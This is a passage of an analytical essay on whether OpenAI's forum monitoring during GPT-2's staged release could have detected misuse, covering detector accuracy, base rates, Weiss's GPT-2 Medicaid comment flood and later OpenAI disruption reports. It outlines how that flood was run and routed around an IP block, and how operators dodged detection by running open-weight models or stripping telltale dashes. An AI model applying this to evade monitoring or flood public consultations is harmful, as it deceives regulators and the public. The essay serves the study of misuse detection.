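Zhang also had a reason for publishing that didn't depend on GPT-2 being weak. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People are harder to fool if they know that photos can be faked, whereas knowing about bombs doesn't protect anyone from fallout. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to learn what GPT-2 could do. For an especially worrying model he would accept a short delay if the developer committed to a release date in advance, which would leave little need for a finding about misuse.

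Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought the danger was real but saw no point in withholding GPT-2. In February 2019 he wrote on his blog, *Approximately Correct*, that he had taken the risk seriously since 2015, when he trained an earlier kind of neural network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he considered GPT-2 an ordinary step forward that any of dozens of equally strong laboratories could be expected to make "in a month or two". When a reader objected that OpenAI had admitted others could reproduce the work and only hoped to gain some time for discussion, Lipton answered that withholding this particular model achieved nothing.

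If he was right, the quality of OpenAI's monitoring wouldn't matter. Even if it had caught a gang using 774M for phishing, keeping 1.5B back would have protected nobody for long, because another laboratory would soon have published something similar.

Lipton's forecast was too short. About six months passed before two graduate students published a rough equivalent of the full model, and until then an abuser without the means to train one had to use a smaller model. But the argument became much stronger with time. In terms of the inequality, *r* was fairly high in May, when nobody had published a model like 1.5B, and low by November, when several groups had. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August that she didn't find staged release particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate. OpenAI cited its finding in support of releasing both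 774M and 1.5B, but the finding mattered much less by the time of the second release.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, cared more about what defenders could do. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who can't study a model will have no defence when abusers build a better one. Vanya Cohen, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. On this reasoning, a confirmed case of misuse would have been a reason to give researchers the model sooner. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model "enables misuse itself" and that no defence is impenetrable.

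Some supporters of staged release cared just as little about what the monitoring found. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told Leahy that he didn't expect the direct effects of releasing a GPT-2 replica to be very bad. He mainly wanted laboratories to get into the habit of caution before they built far more powerful systems. This changed Leahy's mind about publishing. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he wrote that releasing his weaker model would probably still have some effect, and would undermine his message in any case.

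Cameron also told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. People who saw withholding GPT-2 as a rehearsal could consider it useful whether or not OpenAI found any misuse.

### Where the views part

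These views are largely compatible. None of the critics disputed that OpenAI found no confirmed misuse where it looked. Someone can consistently believe that finding no misuse by trolls was informative, that finding none by states was not, and that other people's models had made the decision less important by November. OpenAI's authors came close to believing all three.

Zhang thought there would be little misuse to find because GPT-2's text was useless to abusers, whereas Zelikman feared there would be a lot that nobody could detect. Either belief is a reason to give OpenAI's finding little weight, which makes the two views look more alike than they are, but it is much harder to hold both than to hold one.

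**What was visible.** OpenAI assumed that the people who gained most from free model weights would mostly discuss their plans in public. This seems right for some harassers but doubtful for fraudsters. A study of how earlier spam and disinformation campaigns were discovered would help settle the question, particularly if it showed how often someone had mentioned the campaign on a forum first. Someone other than the developer could also do the monitoring. Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *GPT2, Five Years On* (2024) that he had become wary of policies based on "a very confident risk model". He was still confident that governments should monitor the effects of AI on society, as OpenAI had suggested in its first post on GPT-2.

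How much people should have learned from OpenAI finding no misuse depends on what they expected beforehand. Researchers who thought GPT-2 was harmless had expected OpenAI to find none, so they learned nothing new. People who thought abuse would stay hidden had expected the same, and they didn't learn much either. The result should have changed the minds only of those who thought misuse was both likely and likely to be detected. This fairly describes OpenAI in February, at least regarding less skilled abusers, and helps explain why OpenAI took more from the finding than its critics did.

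Finding no misuse for nine months is what one would expect if the fear was groundless, but also if it was merely early. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a passage in which Clark compares predicting the effects of AI to playing the financial markets, where someone can have the right idea about the future and still have little chance of timing it correctly.

Whether the finding carries over to a larger model depends partly on why abusers ignored the smaller ones. OpenAI wrote in November that people were more likely to misuse text generators if the output became "more reliable and coherent". If abusers ignored the smaller models because the text wasn't good enough, as Zhang's argument suggests, then a better model removes that obstacle, and the lack of earlier misuse is a poor guide to what they will do next. If they ignored GPT-2 because they already had cheap ways to produce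 spam and propaganda, a modest improvement in the text might not tempt them.

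## Which misuse could have been seen

OpenAI's forum monitoring relied on abusers discussing their misuse somewhere OpenAI was reading. If they kept quiet, OpenAI would learn of it only if someone recognized the text as machine-generated and reported it, and either step could easily fail.

### From download to discovery

Suppose a fraudster downloaded the 774M model in September 2019, adapted it to write phishing emails and sent them. For OpenAI to find out, people would have to suspect that a machine wrote the emails, connect them with GPT-2 in particular, and tell OpenAI.

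Downloading the model reveals very little about how someone will use it. Max Woolf's tutorial *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* explains that Google's servers host the models and that anyone with a Google account can load one onto a virtual machine that Google lends for free. A fraudster who followed these instructions would look much like a student doing the same. He could also copy the weights from a friend instead of downloading them.

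He can adapt the model on the same free machine by uploading a file of sample text. OpenAI sees none of this. If he gets stuck, he may ask for help in public or share his code, so forum monitoring is most likely to find him at this stage. But a good tutorial makes him less likely to need help.

A stranger can come across a public post, but emails go to private inboxes, and spam filters may delete many before anyone reads them.

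Readers in 2019 also had little reason to suspect a machine. In a survey for OpenAI, included in an appendix to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed 600 people one GPT-2 news story each, about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Many couldn't follow the story's logic, and several thought it might be "fake news". One complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Nobody wrote that the story had no human author, but the survey asked about the story's credibility, not its author, so some may have wondered without saying so. In another experiment, by Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues, people without training identified machine-written text correctly 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With software that highlighted unlikely words, they were correct 72% of the time.

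Someone who suspects that a language model wrote a text still has to work out which model. By the autumn of 2019 the candidates included Grover, Salesforce's CTRL and the students' replica of GPT-2. For *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 23 bots that identified themselves as automatic writers in their profiles or in related code, but still had to list the technology behind two of them as "unknown".

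Finally, OpenAI has to hear about the misuse. It published an email address in February and a contact form in May, and invited organisations that language models might affect to get in touch. It also talked to activists who work on online abuse and to companies that disinformation campaigns might target. This made reporting easier for people who already suspected GPT-2. But a bank whose customers were receiving phishing emails would more likely have gone to the police or an email provider than to OpenAI.

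The losses at each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose someone suspects machine-written text in one phishing campaign out of ten, half of those are traced to GPT-2, and OpenAI hears about half of the traced ones. OpenAI would then learn of one campaign in 40.

A large campaign is more likely to be discovered than a small one, which matters because OpenAI mainly feared abuse in bulk. If every message had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading back to OpenAI, a campaign of 100,000 messages would almost certainly be discovered, whereas one of 50 messages would have a 0.5% chance. But the chances aren't really independent, because if recipients take the first thousand emails for ordinary spam, they will probably do the same with the rest. Sending more messages therefore makes people more likely to notice the spam, but not necessarily to ask what wrote it.

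### The request to label

If people labeled GPT-2's output as synthetic, most of the work of identifying it would be unnecessary. In the notes to its code repository, OpenAI recommended "clearly labeling samples as synthetic before wide dissemination", explaining that GPT-2's errors are often too subtle to notice on a quick read.

OpenAI doubted from the start that it could enforce good behaviour through a licence. On the day of the February release, the user cuuupid (2019) asked in *License*, a discussion thread in the repository, whether the model had a licence. Four days later cuuupid suggested an "ethical" licence that would restrict harmful uses, while admitting that it wouldn't do much to limit illegitimate use. A repository maintainer answered that OpenAI had considered the idea but couldn't effectively enforce such a licence by suing people. It therefore chose the MIT licence, which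 lets people do almost anything with the software.

OpenAI added the line about responsible use and labelling in a later version of the licence. It isn't clear when, but it may have been after the final release, since someone in the same thread was still calling it the MIT licence in December 2019. The wording was probably close to OpenAI's *Modified MIT License* (2021) for a component of its image generator DALL-E, which reads "We only ask that you use the model responsibly" and then asks users to indicate that they used it.

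OpenAI apparently never enforced the request. To do so, it would first have had to find unlabelled GPT-2 text and trace it to someone, which is the same problem as finding misuse. Licence terms of this kind are still hard to police. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues for better ways to check whether users keep to them.

Fagni and colleagues collected 23 bots that imitated real people's Twitter accounts, and at least ten of them used GPT-2. This comes close to one of the harms OpenAI feared, but the bots were harmless, largely because they admitted to being bots. Fagni and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was "still no misuse episode" involving generated text on social media. Their collection could hardly have included one, because they had selected only accounts that disclosed that they were bots.

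### Which harms and which abusers

OpenAI's chance of hearing about misuse depended on the kind of harm and the abuser's skill. Nobody has measured these chances, so the table gives rough judgments based on who would see the text and whether the abuser had a reason to talk about it.

| Harm OpenAI feared | Low-skilled abuser | Moderately skilled abuser | Advanced persistent threat |
|---|---|---|---|
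| Misleading news articles | fair, if they boast | fair, if they share their tool | poor |
| Impersonating others | poor | poor | very poor |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | good, if they organise on a forum | fair, if they share their tool | poor |
| Spam and phishing | poor | fair if they sell their tool, otherwise poor | very poor |

Group harassment was the misuse OpenAI had the best chance of seeing, because the organisers have to recruit people. Shared tools are also visible, because a programmer who sells or gives away a spam program has to advertise it or write instructions for it.

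Phishing is probably the largest gap in the monitoring. Phishers send enough messages for a text generator to save them significant work, but they work in private, and each recipient sees only their own copy.

Small-scale impersonation is even harder to see. Someone might fine-tune GPT-2 on a former colleague's messages and write to that person's friends. If the friends discovered the fraud, they would most likely assume the impostor had typed every word. But a person can write ten emails by hand, probably better than GPT-2 would. OpenAI may have missed such cases, but people also had less reason to use GPT-2 for them than for phishing.

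Fake news articles are public, but readers may not recognise them as machine-written. A website full of them might look like any other site that pays very little for its articles. Someone could complain that a story was false without anyone suspecting that GPT-2 wrote it.

OpenAI had removed documents that were less than half English from GPT-2's training data. When its staff typed a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day into the 774M model, the output was mostly English, or Bangla characters that formed no sensible words. The 1.5B model produced Bangla more often, but the text was still incoherent. Running a campaign in Bangla would therefore have required a lot of extra training.

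People also trained versions of GPT-2 for other languages. *BERT Transformer model for Detecting Arabic GPT2 Auto-Generated Tweets* (2021) describes training a detector on texts of 15 to 35 words generated by a small Arabic GPT-2. These examples had to be created because the closest existing collection contained tweets that bots had distributed but people may have written. An Arabic campaign in 2019 was less likely than an English one, but anyone looking for it would have had poorer tools.

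State operations present most of these difficulties at once, because a state agency can work in any language, keep its tools private and operate without recruiting publicly.

### What detectors could do in 2019

Software that recognises machine-written text could, in principle, replace a suspicious reader. OpenAI's best detector was RoBERTa, a language model it had fine-tuned to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 10,000 passages, half from web pages and half from GPT-2, and this test produced the 95% rate that OpenAI reported for the 1.5B model.

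These conditions were fairly easy because each passage was about 350 words long and OpenAI knew which family of models had produced the machine-written half. Accuracy rose above 90% only when a passage reached about 70 words, which is longer than most tweets. Fagni and colleagues noted that nearly all detection research had used longer texts from a single known generator, whereas Twitter posts are short and nobody knows what produced them.

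Fine-tuning could also make detection harder. A simpler method, which used the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to a text, was 83% to 85% accurate on ordinary GPT-2 output. Its accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. David Adelani and colleagues, however, reached 97% on fake Amazon reviews by using Grover as the detector. The results depended a lot on how well the detector suited the text, and someone searching the internet for unknown abusers can't match the two in advance.

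The 95% detector also came too late to help outsiders during the staged release, because OpenAI published it on the same day as the 1.5B model. In May, OpenAI had published a more basic classifier, whose accuracy on 1.5B text ranged from 74% to 93%, depending on the generation settings.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for practical use, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November, it still thought that 95% was too low for a detector to work on its own.

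### Searching a million posts

An accuracy of 95% isn't good enough because people write most of the posts on a real website, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a site's 1,000,000 posts, a detector that is 95% accurate on both human and machine text would flag 950 of those 1,000. It would also flag 5% of the 999,000 human posts, or 49,950. About 2% of the 50,900 flagged posts would be from GPT-2.

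In general, if *b* is the base rate and *a* is the accuracy on both kinds of text, the share of flags that are right is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

| Accuracy | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 91% |

A search of this kind thus requires roughly the accuracy OpenAI estimated, 99.9% to 99.99%. In OpenAI's own test, where half the passages came from GPT-2, a 95% accurate detector would be right in 95% of its flags. On a site where machines wrote one post in ten, it would be right in about two flags out of three. This figure depends heavily on the share of posts written by machines, which nobody knew in 2019.

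Human checkers couldn't easily have sorted out the false alarms. Reading 50,900 flagged posts at one minute each would take about 850 hours, and people were not much better than chance at this task.

Correctly detecting that a text is machine-generated doesn't show misuse. Solaiman and colleagues count among GPT-2's creative uses a section of Reddit where every participant is a bot imitating another part of the site. A perfect detector would flag every post there, though none is meant to deceive anyone.

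### Detectors since then

Detection is much better now, though it didn't improve steadily. OpenAI abandoned a later detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. According to The Decoder, the best, Pangram, made almost no errors in either direction on medium and long passages, and its error rates on short ones were generally below 1%. The other two commercial detectors performed poorly on very short samples (under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth). Free tools can still be very poor; BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title reports that open-source options mislabelled up to 78% of human text.

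In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent AI models. But 200 human texts are too few to show that a detector is good enough for the million-post search. A detector that makes no mistakes on them could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts without a mistake.

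Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed and found few false alarms. It could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI. For that, it relied on tests elsewhere, in which researchers had generated the text themselves. Anyone searching the web for GPT-2 text in 2019 would have had the same problem and a weaker detector.

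### When there is already a suspect

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute argued in their appendix to OpenAI's report that the base-rate problem is much less severe for someone who already suspects a particular group of accounts. In their tests, Grover's detector missed most of the extremist text generated by their fine-tuned models, but it almost never mislabeled human text. If such a detector labels even 1% or 2% of a network's posts as fake, they argued, experts have good reason to suspect that the network is using a language model.

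A detector can miss most machine-written posts and still expose a network, provided it rarely flags human posts by mistake. Suppose a network has published 1,000 posts and the detector wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. If people wrote all the posts, the expected number of flags is 0.1, so 10 or 20 flags would be very hard to explain as chance. If a machine wrote them all, a detector that missed 98% of them would still flag about 20.

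For ten flags in 1,000 posts to be evidence of GPT-2 use, the detector must wrongly flag well under 1% of human posts. At a 1% error rate, it would be expected to flag ten posts even if people had written all 1,000. The Middlebury researchers described their sample as small, so they couldn't establish the error rate that precisely. False flags may also cluster, since people in one extremist group often repeat the same phrases. A detector that mistakes one such phrase for GPT-2's style could wrongly flag many posts at once.

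The method also doesn't help much with finding the network in the first place. On the site with a million posts, a detector that catches 1% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text would flag ten machine-written posts and about 100 human ones. The Middlebury researchers thought that detecting fake extremist text in real time was still unrealistic.

Investigators usually find suspicious networks through the account data that platforms already use against spam. Solaiman and colleagues mention internet addresses, writing speed and connections between users, and cite academic work that identifies bots from time zones, device information and patterns of deleting posts.

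OpenAI had no account data about GPT-2's users on other companies' platforms. It could read public posts, but it couldn't see which accounts shared an address. The platforms could see this, but they could remove a network for coordinated behaviour without finding out whether its posts came from GPT-2, a template or people. Solaiman and colleagues mention conversations with experts about the value of account data, but they don't describe any arrangement for platforms to tell OpenAI when they found text that GPT-2 might have written.

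## What observers with better access found later

OpenAI could not see what people did with GPT-2 on their own machines, but some later observers could see much more. One was a student who ran a bulk campaign himself and knew exactly what he had sent. Another was OpenAI itself, which kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where it could read what customers typed. These records help in judging how much misuse OpenAI would have missed by reading forums in 2019. They don't settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous, since undetected misuse may do little harm.

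### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In late October 2019, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the 774M model, Harvard undergraduate Max Weiss used GPT-2 to flood a US government consultation with comments. The consultation was about Idaho's plan to add work-reporting rules to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation when he realised how easily bots could swamp such consultations, and he wanted the agencies to understand the risk.

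Weiss describes his method in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. He chose the 124M model, although two larger ones were already public, and fine-tuned it with Max Woolf's free code. For training text, he downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent to earlier Medicaid consultations in 17 states. He replaced the names of those states, their big cities and their governors with Idaho's so that the model would write about Idaho. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 he found most coherent and relevant.

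A short program then pasted the comments into the agency's web form one at a time, with a random wait between them. It sent all 1,001 between 26 and 30 October, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. Weiss did this on an old laptop and put the cost at under $100.

Weiss also tested whether people could recognise his comments as a bot's. He recruited respondents online and screened them with six easy examples. The 108 who got at least five right then judged 20 comments each, a mixture of his and other people's. They were right 49.63% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed 31% of his comments to a bot, and 33% of everyone else's.

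The experiment came to light because Weiss reported it. He told the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which ran the consultation, and withdrew every comment on Monday 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed. The next day OpenAI released the 1.5B model and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Weiss doesn't mention contacting OpenAI. The journal Technology Science published his paper on 18 December, and press coverage such as Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) followed that month. OpenAI therefore probably didn't know about the experiment when it decided to release the model.

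This makes the experiment an unplanned test of OpenAI's monitoring. Weiss used GPT-2 in bulk against a real target while OpenAI was looking for such misuse, and anyone could download the results from a government website. The experiment was also close to the astroturfing that Eric Zelikman had feared. But Weiss worked alone and had Woolf's code, so he had no obvious reason to ask for help on a forum or announce what he was doing. In November, when OpenAI took some comfort from seeing people discuss spam without writing any code for it, Weiss had just written and run such code.

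After 897 comments had arrived from one IP address at Harvard, the website began refusing connections from it. Weiss couldn't tell whether the agency or an outside company that handled its web traffic was responsible. He sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without being blocked again. The amount of traffic seems to have triggered the block. The 897 comments stayed on the public record until he withdrew them.

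Weiss's experiment is limited evidence for several reasons. He picked an easy target, a plain text box with no CAPTCHA. He stopped at about 1,000 comments to avoid overwhelming the site, and a campaign lasting months would have given more people a chance to notice it. He also withdrew the comments so quickly that agency staff may never have read them closely. His online respondents spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and a Medicaid specialist with more time might have done better. A student working alone is also a poor stand-in for a harassment group that recruits on a forum, the kind of abuser OpenAI had the best chance of seeing.

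The experiment also can't show how common such campaigns were. Weiss planned from the start to reveal his. A lobbying firm that did the same thing would have left its comments on the record and told nobody, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that there were no others.

According to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, comments like these are not a crisis for US regulators and do not generally undermine the consultation process. That may well be right, but Weiss's experiment is still useful here, because a campaign that OpenAI missed tests its monitoring equally well whether or not the campaign was harmful.

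### What threat analysts could add in 2020

OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, five months after Weiss's paper came out. OpenAI still reported "no successful deployments" since the forum discussion of spring 2019. Presumably it didn't count a trial that the researcher had disclosed and reversed, or it meant only the people whose forums it was reading. Both readings are defensible, but either one makes the claim narrower than it appears.

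OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled abusers was not immediate, but that big improvements in reliability could change this. It gave the example of a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. Someone still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

Weiss's experience suggests this limit hardly matters for a campaign of his size. He threw away about half of what he read and called the selection a relatively quick task. Even at his respondents' pace of 13.5 seconds per comment, reading 2,082 comments would take less than eight hours. Getting a million usable comments this way would take about 7,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for four people. Weiss thought software could do much of the filtering, but he didn't test this. OpenAI's argument seems sound for the very large campaigns it originally feared, but weak for one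 big enough to dominate a single consultation.

For advanced persistent threats, OpenAI relied on its professional analysts, who had noticed no change since GPT-2's release. This is probably the best evidence from the period about state groups, because such analysts study operations that nobody discusses on a forum. But if a propaganda office had saved on wages by using GPT-2 to draft posts that its staff used to write, the posts would have looked much the same. Analysts had a better chance of noticing a sudden jump in volume. That they saw no change is therefore decent evidence that no state group had transformed its work with GPT-2, but much weaker evidence that none had tried it.

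OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes phishing as extremely popular with every kind of group because it takes little money or effort and yields a lot. OpenAI expected language models to make phishing even cheaper, but outside analysts could hardly see that saving.

### When OpenAI could read the prompts

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, without publishing the model's weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation, so OpenAI could examine both.

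OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had started by giving access to a small group of users, reviewing what they planned to do and limiting how much text they could generate. People who downloaded GPT-2 had faced no such checks and had no reason to fear that OpenAI would cut them off.

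OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the risks that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content. Much of this misuse was of kinds that the company hadn't foreseen or had expected to be rare. OpenAI gives two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI had to choose in advance which forums to monitor, so it could miss a seller of dubious pills who used a marketing forum that nobody at OpenAI was reading, or who used no forum at all. With access to the prompts, OpenAI could find misuse that it hadn't thought to look for.

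These findings were only partly surprising, because OpenAI had listed spam among its worries in February 2019 and so had predicted the pill sellers' activity in general terms. Racist role-play breaks the rules of a hosted service, but a user who keeps it private deceives and harasses nobody, so OpenAI might not have counted it as misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI's 2022 account doesn't break down the hundreds of cases by type. Comparing that figure with the 2019 search, which found no misuse, means comparing different definitions of misuse as well as different ways of looking for it.

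OpenAI had at first expected people to generate long misleading articles, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. In a pilot study, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and it came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. If people would have used GPT-2 in the same way, its output would have been harder to find in 2019, because detectors performed worst on short texts.

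Even with access to the prompts, OpenAI wasn't confident that it was seeing everything. In the same post, it admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse it had no clear policy for, and asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

### How later networks came to light

In February 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on the groups it had banned. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network here is a set of accounts that appear to belong to one operation. Most of the networks used ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. OpenAI doesn't always explain how its investigators first noticed a network, but in several cases it gives at least a partial explanation.

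OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as the police to collect fake fines. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

Other cases overlapped with the work of security firms. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on Chinese-language accounts that were using ChatGPT to write phishing emails and develop malware. Proofpoint and Volexity had already published research on what seemed to be the same groups. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI could make that connection only because it had registration records, which it did not have for GPT-2.

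Many users revealed their activities in what they typed. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that some workers in another Cambodian network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Russian operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI described that case and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026.

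At least one group did talk where others could read it. OpenAI linked some accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because it saw the criminals posting evidence of their activities in a channel on Telegram, a messaging app. OpenAI had hoped to find much the same kind of trace on forums in 2019, so such places were worth reading. OpenAI doesn't say whether it found the channel or the accounts first.

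In some of these operations, AI wrote only a small part of the output. In 2026, OpenAI noticed some machine-written social media posts and traced them to the website of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had written none of the site's articles. Investigators checked a sample of 36 and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet. The Russian operation from October 2026 had a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by these employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

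So people can discover an operation without discovering that it used a language model. A journalist could have exposed the Burke Institute through its stolen articles alone, without asking who wrote its posts. The same could have happened with a GPT-2 user in 2019.

Even someone who can read the full prompts often can't tell what a user intends. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify some code or build a website, which an honest customer and a criminal might word the same way. Its investigators look for patterns across many requests instead.

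### Models that people run themselves

OpenAI ran GPT-3 and ChatGPT on its own servers, so later open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, are a closer comparison for GPT-2. There is much less evidence about how misuse of open-weight models comes to light, and some of the most detailed evidence is indirect.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

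The user also brought in other status reports, which described what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. They also described extensive use of AI on the operators' own machines. According to one report, the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

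Investigators could confirm some of the other claims. The status report on Takaichi named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and they found accounts spreading it on several platforms from late October 2025. The campaign drew very little attention, with at most four views on each of its YouTube videos. None of the material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

The operators allegedly ran open-weight models in private, and OpenAI learned of this only because one user asked for help with the wording of a report on its service, where the company could read it. If the user had polished the reports with Qwen instead, OpenAI would probably have seen nothing. According to the user, the platforms still took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, perhaps without knowing what had written the posts.

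OpenAI had a similarly partial view of the phishing group that overlapped with Proofpoint's and Volexity's research. Its members asked ChatGPT how they might automate more of their work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't find out whether they did. An investigator who monitors only a hosted service loses sight of people who switch to running their own model, and everyone who used GPT-2 ran their own from the beginning.

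These cases come from a company that competes with the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen. The main claim about those models relies on one user's reports to superiors, who may have wanted to hear about impressive technology. The cases are better evidence of how such misuse is discovered than of how common it is.

### Clues in the text

Outsiders can sometimes find machine-written text without access to accounts or prompts, if the writer is careless. Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov did so in *Tortured phrases* (2021), a study of odd wording in scientific papers. They noticed strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and found many in a single journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on the journal's recent abstracts and several comparison sets, and it flagged far more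 of the journal's abstracts as synthetic.

This may be the closest thing to a discovery of GPT-2 misuse, but it is uncertain. Free websites can reword text automatically, and Cabanac and colleagues suspected that some authors had used them to pad their papers. A detector trained on GPT-2 could plausibly misclassify such text as GPT-2's. So even after finding the suspect papers, reading them closely and testing them with the right detector, the researchers couldn't be sure which tool had produced the text. They published in July 2021, about 20 months after OpenAI finished its staged release.

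In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts by searching for ChatGPT refusals that some accounts had posted by mistake. Such refusals tend to open with words like "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. The accounts used stolen photographs and replied to one another to look like real people. Existing detectors, which Yang and Menczer tried on the network's tweets, could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones.

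Better access is of limited use to observers who aren't looking at the right accounts. Fox8's operators apparently used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have seen their prompts. OpenAI may have known about the operators, but the public learned of them from two university researchers who had used a search tool.

Clues like this don't last. By 2025 many people regarded the long dash as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI noticed one scam network asking ChatGPT to leave it out or deleting it by hand. Investigators who rely on stray phrases mostly catch people who don't check their output. Weiss checked his output, and nobody in his survey could reliably pick it out.

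### Why the later counts can't be read back into 2019

OpenAI found no confirmed case of misuse when it couldn't read prompts, and hundreds of cases once it could. That difference doesn't by itself show that OpenAI missed a lot of misuse of GPT-2. The number of cases found depends on both how many occurred and what share of them someone noticed, and both probably rose after 2019.

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 and wrote much better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI reported that people found it difficult to distinguish several paragraphs of its text from human writing, and called this "a concerning milestone". ChatGPT then required no technical skill, cost little or nothing to use, and could translate, write code and answer questions as well as write prose. Many of the later abusers would not have bothered with the models of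 2019. For example, a scam boss in Cambodia who wanted messages translated into Indonesian had no use for GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained almost entirely on English.

How cases were discovered is a better guide than how many there were, because it shows where abusers leave traces. But some of those traces could not have existed for GPT-2.

| What gave the misuse away | Later example | Could it have exposed a GPT-2 user in 2019? |
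|---|---|---|
| the user's own prompts | status reports that a Chinese user asked ChatGPT to polish | no, because OpenAI never saw the prompts |
| a tip from another company | WhatsApp and the Cambodian scams | yes, if the company suspected GPT-2 |
| posts in a public chat group | Russian-speaking malware developers | yes, if OpenAI was reading that group |
| refusals posted by mistake | fox8 | no, because GPT-2 had no training to refuse requests |
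| odd phrases in published text | journal abstracts | possibly, but tracing them to GPT-2 would be hard |
| the user's own disclosure | Weiss | yes, and it did |

Only one of these examples could have come from reading forums. That is a reason to think forum monitoring would have missed most operations run by people who had no need to talk about them, but the examples are few and biased against forums. They rely heavily on OpenAI's own records because its reports cover people who used its service. A criminal who ran a model at home would not appear in those records, even if he boasted about it on a forum.

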